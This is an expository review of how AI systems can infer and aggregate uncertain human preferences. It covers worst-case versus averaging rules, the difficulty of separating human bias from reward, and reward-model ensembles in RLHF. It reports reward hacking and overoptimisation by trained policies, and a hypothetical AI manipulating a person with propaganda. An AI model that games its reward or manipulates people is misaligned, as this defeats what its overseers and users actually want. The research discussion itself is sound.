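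The averaging AI can also allow for doubt about whether the opponent exists. Suppose that if there is no such opponent, the mine is equally likely to be on either road. If the AI gives less than a 75% probability to an opponent who can predict it, it should always go north. Above 75%, it should randomise. An AI using the minimum rule randomises however weak the evidence for an opponent is. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) criticises worst-case rules in general for assuming that Nature reacts to one's choice, whatever the evidence suggests.

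A figure to compare with the 75% is hard to get. *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015) says that data about unknown attackers are usually missing in security. It therefore uses a worst-case rule there, and accepts that the result may be more pessimistic than a better-informed Bayesian decision.

How much this matters for value learning depends on what the adversary controls. The woman who needs a home doesn't change her preferences to thwart the AI, so her case has no opponent like the one who chooses where the mine goes. But a property developer who wanted to sell flats could tamper with the data the AI learns from, and would do so where it made the most difference. An averaging AI could prepare for such tampering only if its designers had thought of it.

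### When the designers make mistakes

If the designers get n₁, n₂ or n₃ wrong, they only multiply parts of U by a constant, which Armstrong thinks usually has a small effect. He contrasts this with the usual view in alignment that a little sloppiness almost guarantees disaster.

The bargain from the earlier example partly supports him. The AI accepted one failure in return for a doubling because it thought that one variable in five was necessary. If two in five are necessary, the bargain is still good, with a true average of 13.2 instead of 11. If three are necessary, the bargain is a mistake, but the true average falls only to 8.8. If all five are necessary, the true average falls to zero.

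Putting a variable in the wrong group is more dangerous. Suppose the designers list four valuable variables, again 10, 8, 3 and 1, and don't realise that the last one is necessary. The AI can cut that variable to 0 to raise the highest one from 10 to 12. This raises U from 11 to 11.5, so an averaging AI makes the trade and destroys everything, but it lowers the minimum from 4 to 3, so an AI that maximises μ refuses.

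Here the minimum protected people from a mistake nobody had noticed, because it protects the lowest value regardless of why it is lowest. But this protection isn't reliable. If the AI could use the lost variable to raise the 3 to 4.5 instead, μ would rise from 4 to 4.5, and an AI using the minimum would make the trade too.

Armstrong would reply that the designers should include the possibility of such mistakes in U. If they give even a 5% probability to the hypothesis that losing the variable makes everything else worthless, U after the trade is 10.9, and the averaging AI also refuses. So his argument holds for mistakes the designers suspect, but they have no reason to adjust U for other mistakes, and the minimum may still help with those.

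Demski makes the related complaint in *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* that putting a probability distribution over utility functions only moves the problem to specifying that distribution correctly, and provides no new formal guarantee. He prefers to assume an adversary with limited power to deceive the AI about its utility function. The adversary might use all of that power to make one terrible option look excellent, or spread it over many options. Choosing somewhat at random, as a quantilizer does, limits the damage.

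A commenter doubted that this helped, since describing the right class of adversaries may be about as hard as describing the right class of utility functions. The designers have to say how many options the adversary can corrupt, and they can get that wrong too. But they don't have to say which options, which is what they are least likely to know.

The AI could also use evidence about its designers. People tend to be overconfident, so the probabilities they supply for rare disasters may be too low. If the designers knew by how much, they could raise them. *Knightian uncertainty* rejects the minimum of the expectations as a rule for idealised reasoners, but allows that it may be a useful heuristic for people, who are overconfident and rarely measure their options in real units of utility. An AI that reasons flawlessly may still inherit people's overconfidence if its candidates and probabilities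 come from them.

Armstrong concludes that maximising U would probably be safer than maximising μ, but grants there may be a practical case for the minimum. People may be trying to be too clever when they write down all their preferences and tradeoffs, in which case a cruder rule might work better. Ideally, the AI would allow for this and construct a good U by itself. He concedes that this may also be too clever, because we may be unable to program an AI to correct for our biases in estimating our own biases.

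## Whether an AI can model human bias

In his 2019 post on defeating Goodhart's law, Armstrong sketched a way for an AI to correct for people's biases about their own biases, by learning from their behaviour how far they underestimate their own uncertainty. Two years later, he doubted that people could program an AI to make such corrections.

He illustrates this with a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses a point for every turn it takes. The designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby, so the robot avoids the baby but runs over some vases, which the designers also valued but hadn't mentioned. Armstrong would have the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people don't want crushed. In his improved version, the robot faces six types of unfamiliar object. It has estimated from a few labelled examples that people value about one object in six, and that the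 penalty for crushing a valued object is 10 points. Its best route takes 9 turns and runs over two objects, for an expected score of −12.3.

That route is best only if the estimate of one in six is right. Armstrong imagines that people start with an estimate of 1/12 and raise it to 1/9 after the robot has crushed too many things. After hearing repeatedly that they still underestimate, they raise it to 1/6 and stop there. In hindsight, however, they turn out to value one object in three. The robot has seen every revision fall short in the same direction, so it goes directly to 1/3 and chooses a route that crosses only one object. Suppose that route takes 11 turns:

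| Share of objects people value | Expected score, 9 turns and two objects | Expected score, 11 turns and one object |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | **−10.7** | −11.8 |
| 1/9 | **−11.2** | −12.1 |
| 1/6 | **−12.3** | −12.7 |
| 1/3 | −15.7 | **−14.3** |

The robot gets the figure of 1/3 by treating people's hindsight as correct. Armstrong compares this correction to the cure for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even when they try to allow for that tendency. The cure is to look at how long similar projects took. But anyone can check when a project was finished, whereas the robot has only people's earlier and later opinions about what a vase is worth.

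Hindsight can be biased too. People who have just watched a robot crush a vase may overrate vases. If the true share is 1/6, people were right to stop there, and the robot's correction loses them a third of a point on average. If the true share is 1/2, the correction is too small. People give the same series of answers in either case, so the robot can't tell from them whether to trust hindsight. A commenter suggested that the AI flag judgements that look mistaken for a person to recheck. This would catch slips, but the AI would still have to take the second judgement as true.

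The cryptographer Wei Dai asked how the AI would find an error that the designers' stated uncertainty rules out. Suppose some kind of computation is terrible, but the designers gave it a value of zero with no uncertainty. The AI would then assign a probability of 1 to the computation being harmless, and no evidence can lower a probability of 1. Armstrong replied that this part of his proposal was underdeveloped. He wrote in his post that the AI would need a model broad enough to contain all human uncertainty, including kinds that nobody has thought of yet, and admitted that some may not fit.

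Dai also asked whether the AI's uncertainty would ever go away, and Armstrong said it never would completely. Dai objected that the AI might then waste astronomical resources on values people don't have. It might even obstruct people who tried to work out their real values, since those could differ from its own. People would need to be able to shut it down, and their safety would then depend mostly on that ability. Armstrong thought the waste could be worth accepting to avoid Goodhart effects, especially if human values have diminishing returns, as he believes.

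### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) had already shown, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, why an AI can't get such a verdict from behaviour alone. They divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function R describes what she wants. The planner p, which contains all her rationality and biases, turns a reward function into a policy specifying what she does in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows π exactly.

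Even this knowledge rules out no reward function, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Three degenerate pairs are always compatible:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces π whatever she wants.
- She wants to do exactly what she does. The reward is 1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for every other action, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
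- She wants to avoid doing what she does. The reward is −1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for every other action, and her planner picks the worst one.

A sensible account of Miriam's behavior has an opposite that fits the behavior equally well. For example, she may get vaccinated because she wants to avoid the flu, or she may want to catch the flu and systematically choose the worst way to do it.

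More observation doesn't help. Offering a free bus pass to the person who cycles to work could ordinarily show whether she wants to save money or likes the exercise, but here the AI already knows what she would do with one, and every compatible pair predicts it correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They also apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that without further assumptions, an AI's loss is at least half the maximum under some reward function, whatever the AI does.

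This is a problem for both rules if the candidates are planner-reward pairs. An averaging AI raises the probability of pairs that predict her behaviour well, but all the compatible pairs predict it equally well, so their relative probabilities stay where the designers set them. An AI using the minimum rule has both R and −R on its list, so it can guarantee nothing better than an option that is neutral between them.

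### Why simplicity doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple a pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

A program that describes any compatible pair can also compute π, since it only needs to apply p to R. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself. But each degenerate pair consists of π and a few extra lines of code, so it is about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The opposite of a sensible account is also about as simple as the original, because a program can get it by reversing two signs. (Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is very short. The argument covers languages in which these basic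 operations take little code.)

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, though they present this as a conjecture. An account of someone's anchoring bias, for instance, has to specify how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay, and why it does so more for chocolate than for wine. A record of what she pays doesn't contain that information, because it doesn't show what she would have paid without the bias. A sensible pair also has to settle what counts as a mistake, and people's judgements about that vary between cultures, between individuals, and within one person depending on the order of the questions. Counting a program's running time as part of its complexity doesn't appear to solve the problem, and neither does requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex.

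If the AI can influence the person, a wrong account can also encourage it to manipulate her. Suppose she scores 10 under her real reward function if the AI leaves her alone. The AI could instead use propaganda to give her a new goal that is very easy to satisfy. She would then score 9 under her real reward function and 200 under the new one. If the AI gives a 1% probability to the account on which the new goal is what she really wants after the propaganda, manipulation averages 10.9, so an averaging AI manipulates her. An AI using the minimum rule compares 10 with 9 and leaves her alone. But if her own biased choices would have earned her only 8, both rules favour manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational human". They note that their model doesn't yet represent self-determination, which people may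 value for its own sake.

### Assumptions that would narrow the list

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs normative assumptions, such as what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't learn them from observation alone. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

One possible assumption concerns what goes on inside a person's head. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing with great confidence. She calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. She takes the same action in both cases, even though her reward functions for this hand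 are exact opposites. The AI could tell the two explanations apart if it could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's confidence. But it would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that also requires assumptions.

A more common assumption is that people are close to rational. This rules out the explanation that Miriam wants to catch the flu, but not the explanation that people want to do exactly what they do, because that would make everyone perfectly rational. The designers therefore also have to restrict the reward function, for example by making it depend on what happens rather than on which action the person takes.

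### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether assumptions like these are enough in practice. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Under noisy rationality, an AI can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. An AI that assumed she overvalues short-term rewards might decide she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so she could write it again.

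Shah and colleagues replaced the fixed model of bias with a neural network that learns to plan as the person does. The AI then adjusts the reward function until the network's plans match the person's behaviour. The researchers assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and that rewards depend on where she is and not on how she moves. They tested two versions, each with a further assumption. In one, they gave the AI the person's true rewards in 7,000 tasks and had it infer them in another 1,000. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal, so the network started by imitating an optimal planner and learned her bias from there.

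The people were simulated. Some planned optimally, some looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations or planned around them, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a version that made random errors. They moved around random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had a reward or penalty. The researchers measured how much of the available reward an optimal planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards:

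| Method | Reward collected, average over all simulated people | Reward collected, optimal person | Optimal person's moves predicted in new grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network, learns bias from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network, learns bias from an optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
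| Network, learns bias and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | **72.4%** |
| Exact planner, assumes optimality | 71.9% | **98.1%** | 25.7% |

On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but using a network reduced the reward recovered. For an optimal person, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward, while the networks that learned the bias recovered 87% to 89%. The exact planner also beat them for every biased person who made no random errors, even though it wrongly assumed that those people were optimal. It did badly with four of the six types of people who made random errors, recovering only 8.7% of the reward when the person had no other bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, AIs would need something between learning biases freely and assuming known ones.

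The last column shows that a model can predict behaviour well without understanding it. The network that learned everything from scratch predicted the person's moves best but recovered almost none of her rewards, while the exact planner predicted worst but recovered almost all of her rewards. High accuracy is difficult because several moves are often equally good. The same pattern held for people with various biases. This is to be expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because a flexible enough model can combine a wrong reward function with a wrong planner and still predict the behaviour.

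### Assuming the wrong bias

Researchers usually test bias models on simulated people because they can't directly observe a real person's reward function. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, explain that experimenters would have to infer real subjects' rewards from their behavior or reports. If the experimenters misunderstood the subjects' biases, they would "remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences".

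Chan and colleagues represented each bias as a change to the equation that an optimal planner uses to value actions. A short-sighted person, for example, discounts future rewards too steeply, and someone with an illusion of control treats likely outcomes as nearly certain. The researchers simulated eight kinds of irrationality, each at several strengths, in 20 small random environments. The AI had to identify the true reward function from 64 possibilities after watching up to 30 actions.

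When a simulated person had a systematic bias, an AI that assumed noisy rationality could make inferences so poor that it would have done better to keep its starting probabilities. In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. The AI concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more to her than the near one, and it becomes more confident of this as it sees more of the same behaviour.

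The AI didn't need an exact model of the bias to avoid this. In many cases, an AI that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. It also did better if it correctly assumed that the person was short-sighted but got the form wrong, for example by assuming steep discounting instead of a fixed horizon. This is encouraging for designers who know roughly how people go wrong, though it doesn't help with biases that nobody has identified.

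Biased behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the AI models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them, so the AI gave the true function a probability of about 25%, the same as guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake, but only if she cared enough about speed. After watching her, the AI typically gave the true function a probability of about 50%.

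Random errors can carry information about tradeoff weights in the same way. A perfectly rational woman who prefers the cottage to the flat chooses it every time, whether she prefers it slightly or strongly. If she chooses with random error, how often she picks the cottage shows how strongly she prefers it. Under one common version of noisy rationality, she picks the cottage 73% of the time if it is better by 1 point and 95% of the time if it is better by 3. But the AI has to know why she wavers. If she sometimes picks the flat because she is tired, and the AI doesn't account for that, it will underestimate how much she prefers the cottage.

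### How accurate the model has to be

Chan and colleagues compared large errors in the model of the person with smaller ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small enough error is always safe. They measured the model's error by how much its predicted probabilities differ from the person's real ones, and the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

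Their negative result applies when actions vary continuously. For any model and any set of observations, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true reward parameters are very far from those the AI infers. In their example, options run from 0 to 1, and a parameter θ between 0 and 1 determines which end the person prefers. The AI sees her choose 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but she greatly overrates a very narrow range of options around 1. Because the range is so narrow, she rarely departs from the model, but the AI's only observation happens to fall inside it.

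Hong and colleagues consider such a person contrived and offer a more hopeful theorem. It assumes that, for both the real person and the model, the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most 2D/c, where D is the average difference between the predicted and real probabilities in the situations the person encounters. The limit on the error therefore shrinks in proportion to D as the model improves, but grows as c gets closer to zero.

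The assumption can fail in simple cases. In one grid of nine squares, going up is best if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The probability of going up therefore falls and then rises again as the reward increases, which the assumption doesn't allow.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated people who misjudged how their moves would work, were short-sighted, or were still learning the task. In each case, small errors in the model accompanied small errors in the inferred reward. They then collected data from ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them and gave the AI a series of models that ranged from a near-optimal pilot to this imitation. As the model became more accurate, the AI's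 estimate of the pad's location improved, and there was no sign that a small error in the model could cause a large error in the estimate.

This is some of the best evidence that the approach can work with real human mistakes, but the task was unusually easy to check. The AI had to infer a single number that the game had set, so the experimenters knew the right answer, which nobody does for most human values.

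Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors are harmless. They first define when two reward functions are close enough, for example when they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that this happens if and only if one can turn the first function into the second by a combination of three changes:

- multiplying all rewards by the same positive number,
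- adding a bonus for entering a state and taking it back on leaving, with an adjustment for discounting,
- moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

Suppose an AI's model of a person would lead it to a reward function equivalent to hers if the model were correct. An error in the model is then harmless if and only if she behaves exactly as the model predicts for a reward function equivalent to her own.

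Suppose an AI misjudges how noisy a person's choices are. Under noisy rationality, someone who chooses twice as consistently behaves like someone whose rewards are all twice as large. The AI therefore gets the size of the rewards wrong but still ranks policies correctly, so the error is harmless if only the ranking matters. Misjudging a short-sighted person can do more harm. If she takes 1 point now over 3 points later and the AI assumes she is patient, it will infer that she values the later reward less, which reverses her real preference.

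An error that is harmless for one reward function can do harm when the AI combines several, because averaging and the worst-case rule both depend on the candidates' units. If the AI assumes different amounts of noise under different candidates, it makes some candidates' scores too large, which gives them too much influence on the average. Normalising can remove this effect.

Requiring exactly the same ranking does not distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that a very mild error in the model of the person can still produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

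Skalse and Abate also criticise the way Hong and colleagues measured errors. Two reward functions that score the same outcome 0.01 and −0.01 are numerically very close but lead to opposite choices. They add that it is unclear how often the assumption about curvature holds, which Hong and colleagues acknowledge. But Skalse and Abate's own standard is demanding, because the error has to be small for every reward function under consideration, whereas Hong and colleagues average over the data that one person with one true reward function is likely to produce. It is therefore possible both that modest errors usually do little harm and that no general guarantee exists. The rare bad cases matter more for an AI that optimises hard than for one that suggests songs.

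### Predicting choices and finding the errors in them

Even a perfect predictor of human choices would not be a bias model. Consider a student who chooses the safe bet but asks a higher price for the long shot. A good predictor forecasts both answers without showing whether she misjudged the price or made the wrong choice. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the predictor supplies the human policy π, which they assumed the AI already knew, but doesn't divide it into a planner and a reward function.

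A commenter on Armstrong's 2019 post suggested that the best predictive model of a person might be something like a microscopic simulation of her body, with no goals in it. The commenter therefore wanted an AI to judge models of people by other standards as well as by their predictions, though it was still unclear what those standards should be.

Language models might supply some of these standards, since they learn from text in which people explain one another's motives and mistakes. They may have learned the normative assumptions that people share, which would exclude the absurd account of Miriam and the flu. They may also have learned people's blind spots about bias. A test that scores a model by its agreement with human judges would mark answers that reflect those blind spots as correct.

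An AI could instead ask the student which of her answers she stands by, or predict what she would say after thinking it over. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews suggest that this would settle many cases but not all, and that some people revise an answer only under pressure. The designers still have to decide how much argument the AI may use, and whether an answer given under pressure is a correction or a new mistake.

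## What happens with trained reward models

Most developers who train language models on human preferences use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices to score each answer. The training usually assumes noisy rationality, which means that the chance a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. The developers then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores. They normally subtract from the score a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's behaviour has moved from where it started. A simpler method, best-of-n, samples n answers from the unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest score.

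A reward model is a proxy for the raters' judgement. Developers who train several on the same comparisons get an ensemble, and each member is a candidate in the sense used so far. If the members are R₁ to R_k, there are three common ways to score an answer a:

- Mean: (R₁(a) + … + R_k(a))/k
- Minimum: the lowest of R₁(a), …, R_k(a)
- Mean less a penalty: the mean minus λ times the variance of the k scores, where λ sets the degree of caution

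The minimum in this list lowers each answer's score before the scores are averaged over the policy's answers, so it is the expectation of the minimum.

Here is an invented example with five reward models and λ = 0.5:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | **1.0** | **1.0** |
| Off-topic | 5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | **1.4** | 0.5 | −0.22 |

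One faulty model is enough to make the off-topic answer win under the mean, though it loses under both cautious rules. But if the policy finds a padded, empty answer that all five models score at 2, that answer wins under every rule.

The penalty also has a flaw, because it lowers an answer's result for unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones. An answer with scores of 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 4.1 scores higher than the plain answer with every model, but it gets 0.98 after the penalty and loses.

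The cautious rules also need the models' scores to share a zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that comparisons determine only the differences between a model's scores for a prompt. Any constant can be added to all of those scores, which makes a minimum or median across models meaningless. To fix this, they add a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

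### Experiments with a simulated rater

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a policy is strongly optimised against a reward model. Human raters are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised against a proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose for a while and then fell, even though the proxy score kept improving. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law. Larger proxies and more data reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

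*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares the three rules in nearly the same set-up. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble usually had five proxies, which were trained on the same 46,000 prompts and differed only in their random seeds. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters, who typically agree with each other 60% to 75% of the time.

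The best-of-n tests used up to 12,500 sampled answers per prompt. All three rules ended with a higher gold score than single proxies on average, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never fell with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did fall with the mean when the labels were noisy.

With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 to stop overoptimisation, and lost a good deal of performance. Ensembles of four or five members did noticeably better than ensembles of three.

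Coste and colleagues argue that a policy trained on the mean can exploit any one member that overrates an answer, whereas training on the minimum protects against overoptimisation as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it. The members' scores fit this explanation. With noisy labels, their variance grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty.

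These are the clearest results in favour of caution, but they concern random error. If someone flips a quarter of the labels at random, the better answer still wins three comparisons in four, so enough data would recover the gold model's ranking. The gold model both supplied the labels and judged the final answers, so the labels were right by definition except where they were flipped. The experiment therefore could not include a rater who consistently prefers the worse answer.

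### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed within each size. For each of three tasks, they fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were helpful dialogue, summaries of Reddit posts, and factually accurate news summaries.

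On held-out data like the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points depending on the task and size. But in the dialogue and Reddit tasks, two reward models with different pretraining chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining also shared more of their errors, so each tended to overrate the answers that the others scored highest.

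An ensemble of five models with different pretraining worked better than five fine-tunings of one model. On the Reddit summaries, with the largest reward models and best-of-n, answers chosen by the mean of the ensemble with different pretraining beat the original policy's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. Shared pretraining may explain the negative results with reward ensembles that Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported in 2022, as they suspected.

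How the scores were combined mattered less than which reward models were in the ensemble. The mean usually performed best or nearly best, and the researchers found the minimum worse overall. Cautious rules did slightly better only for the smaller models on the Reddit task, where the researchers suspect the scores were noisier. The contrast with Coste and colleagues may reflect how hard each team optimised. Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-n with at most 64 answers, which gave the policy far fewer chances to produce an answer that one reward model badly overrated.

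Reinforcement learning optimises harder than that, and there even the diverse ensembles failed. As training went on, the policies developed habits that every member rewarded:

- In the dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human data.
- The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original post.
- The news summaries became shorter and left out figures, which made them harder to fault on facts.

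The researchers trained on the mean in these tests, but using the minimum helps little when all the members approve of an answer. The list habit seems to come from the reward models generalising in the same wrong way, because lists were about equally common among the answers raters preferred and those they rejected. Raters did slightly prefer longer and more extractive summaries, and training exaggerated that preference.

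Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated these policies using other models instead of new human raters. One was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, and the other was a general language model not trained on them. They found more reward hacking when they used the general language model. A model trained on the same data is likely to share the raters' biases, and so to overstate how well a policy has done.

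### Bayesian reward models and cheaper ensembles

A Bayesian reward model keeps a probability distribution over its parameters and updates it with each comparison, whereas an ordinary model keeps only the best-fitting parameters. Exact updating is infeasible for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout scores the same answer several times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and uses the spread of scores as a measure of uncertainty. Epistemic neural networks take an extra random input, and varying it produces a range of plausible scores. An ensemble is a cruder approximation, but Coste and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles often outperform more complex Bayesian methods.

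A better probability distribution wouldn't by itself make a policy cautious, so someone still has to choose a cautious rule or build caution into the scores.

Eisenstein and colleagues also doubt that these approximations would catch the habits they found. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well for closely matched answers that resemble the training data, but they can be far too confident about answers that don't. They expect the same of any method that doesn't track how far an answer is from the training data, including Monte Carlo dropout and epistemic neural networks. They recommend work on methods that represent this distance explicitly.

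Much of the later work reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a model in which several small scoring heads share one large network. It reports much less overoptimisation with three heads than with a single score, using a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. Heads that share a network should be at least as prone to shared errors as models that share their pretraining.

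*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other designs, including mixtures of specialised sub-networks and averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. The merged model takes little compute to run, but merging removes the disagreement between models that a minimum or a penalty depends on. The paper warns that single models can still inherit systematic biases.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

A newer variant divides by uncertainty where Coste and colleagues subtracted it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores an action as

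μ/(1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)),

where μ is the average of several value estimates, σ_m is the standard deviation of those estimates, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the ratings from several annotators. With Singha's settings (λ = 2, α = β = 0.5), an action with a mean of 10 and standard deviations that sum to 1 scores 5. One with a mean of 12 and a sum of 3 scores only 3.

The formula works as intended only when μ is positive. An action with a mean of −6 and no uncertainty scores −6, but if the standard deviations sum to 2, it scores −2. Between two actions with the same negative mean, the agent therefore prefers the more uncertain one. As with the minimum, the result depends heavily on where the scale's zero is set.

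Singha didn't test language models. In the main experiments, an agent crosses a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, past traps that appear to be worth 4 but are harmful. On the largest grid, discounting reduced visits to the traps by about 93% compared with standard methods. An ablation on the smallest grid separates the parts of the method:

| Version | Visits to the trap |
|---|---|
| No measure of uncertainty | 16.2 |
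| Both measures of uncertainty, no discounting | 13.5 |
| Discounting by annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounting by disagreement between value estimates only | 4 |
| Discounting by both | 0 |

So measuring uncertainty helped little until the agent acted on it. But the simulated annotators were designed to disagree more at the traps. The noise in one annotator's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.0 there and 0.2 elsewhere. People who are all fooled by the same trap would not disagree about it, and Singha acknowledges that the method would preserve systematic biases in the feedback.

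Some of the reported numbers also seem inconsistent. Two tables give very different counts of the standard method's trap visits on the largest grid (4,290 and 141), though the percentage reductions agree. On the smallest grid, the discounting agent's true return was −4.0, which is what it would get by wandering for all 40 steps with a penalty of 0.1 per step. But its observed return was 9.1, which suggests that it reached the goal. The two returns appear to differ only in how they count traps, which the agent avoided, so these figures are hard to reconcile.

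In two simulated walking tasks, standard methods reached high scores with what Singha interprets as unstable gaits that exploited the simulator. The discounting agent's score stayed near that of a separately trained, stable walker. In another test of random error, the discounting method also remained stable when Singha added noise to the feedback.

### A worst case over preferences

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, October 2026) drops the assumption that a single score explains all comparisons. It starts from a table that gives, for each pair of answers to a prompt, the probability that people prefer the first to the second. Such a table can contain cycles, in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

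An existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a policy π against an opponent ν, each trying to produce the answers people would prefer. The method treats the estimated table as exact. Ahmed and colleagues worry that a small error in the table would reverse preferences with slim margins, so they let an adversary change the table within limits.

Let p* be the estimated probability for one pair and p a rival value. The distance between them is

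p ln(p/p*) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p*)).

A rival table is plausible if these distances, added over all pairs, come to at most ρ, the radius of the set. The policy then maximises its lowest result over every opponent and every plausible table:

max over π of min over ν and p of [W(π, ν, p) − τD(π) + τD(ν)].

W is the probability that people prefer π's answer to ν's under table p. D is the KL divergence from a reference model, and τ is its weight. The objective is a minimum of expectations, so the policy can hedge by mixing answers. If we ignore the KL terms, the result is a lower bound on the win rate against any opponent, provided that the true table is in the set.

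The non-robust method is close to an averaging rule. W is linear in the table, so against a fixed opponent, averaging W over many possible tables gives the same result as computing W from the average table.

The designers choose the radius. Ahmed and colleagues suggest using expert judgement, or statistical bounds that make the set just large enough to include every table that fits the data. The radius can also represent differences between groups of raters. Because all the pairs share one budget, the adversary can concentrate on pairs where the preference is weak. Turning a 54% preference into an even split uses about 0.003 of the budget, compared with about 0.14 for a 75% preference.

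Finding the exact solution is hard in general, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximation with four players: the policy, the opponent, the table, and a multiplier that penalizes the adversary for exceeding its budget. They prove that their algorithm comes within a certain distance of the best floor. Unless a further condition holds, the bound on that distance includes a term of at least ρ/(4τ). In one experiment they use ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, which makes the term at least 1. Since win rates run from 0 to 1, the bound would then guarantee nothing. They also say that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees.

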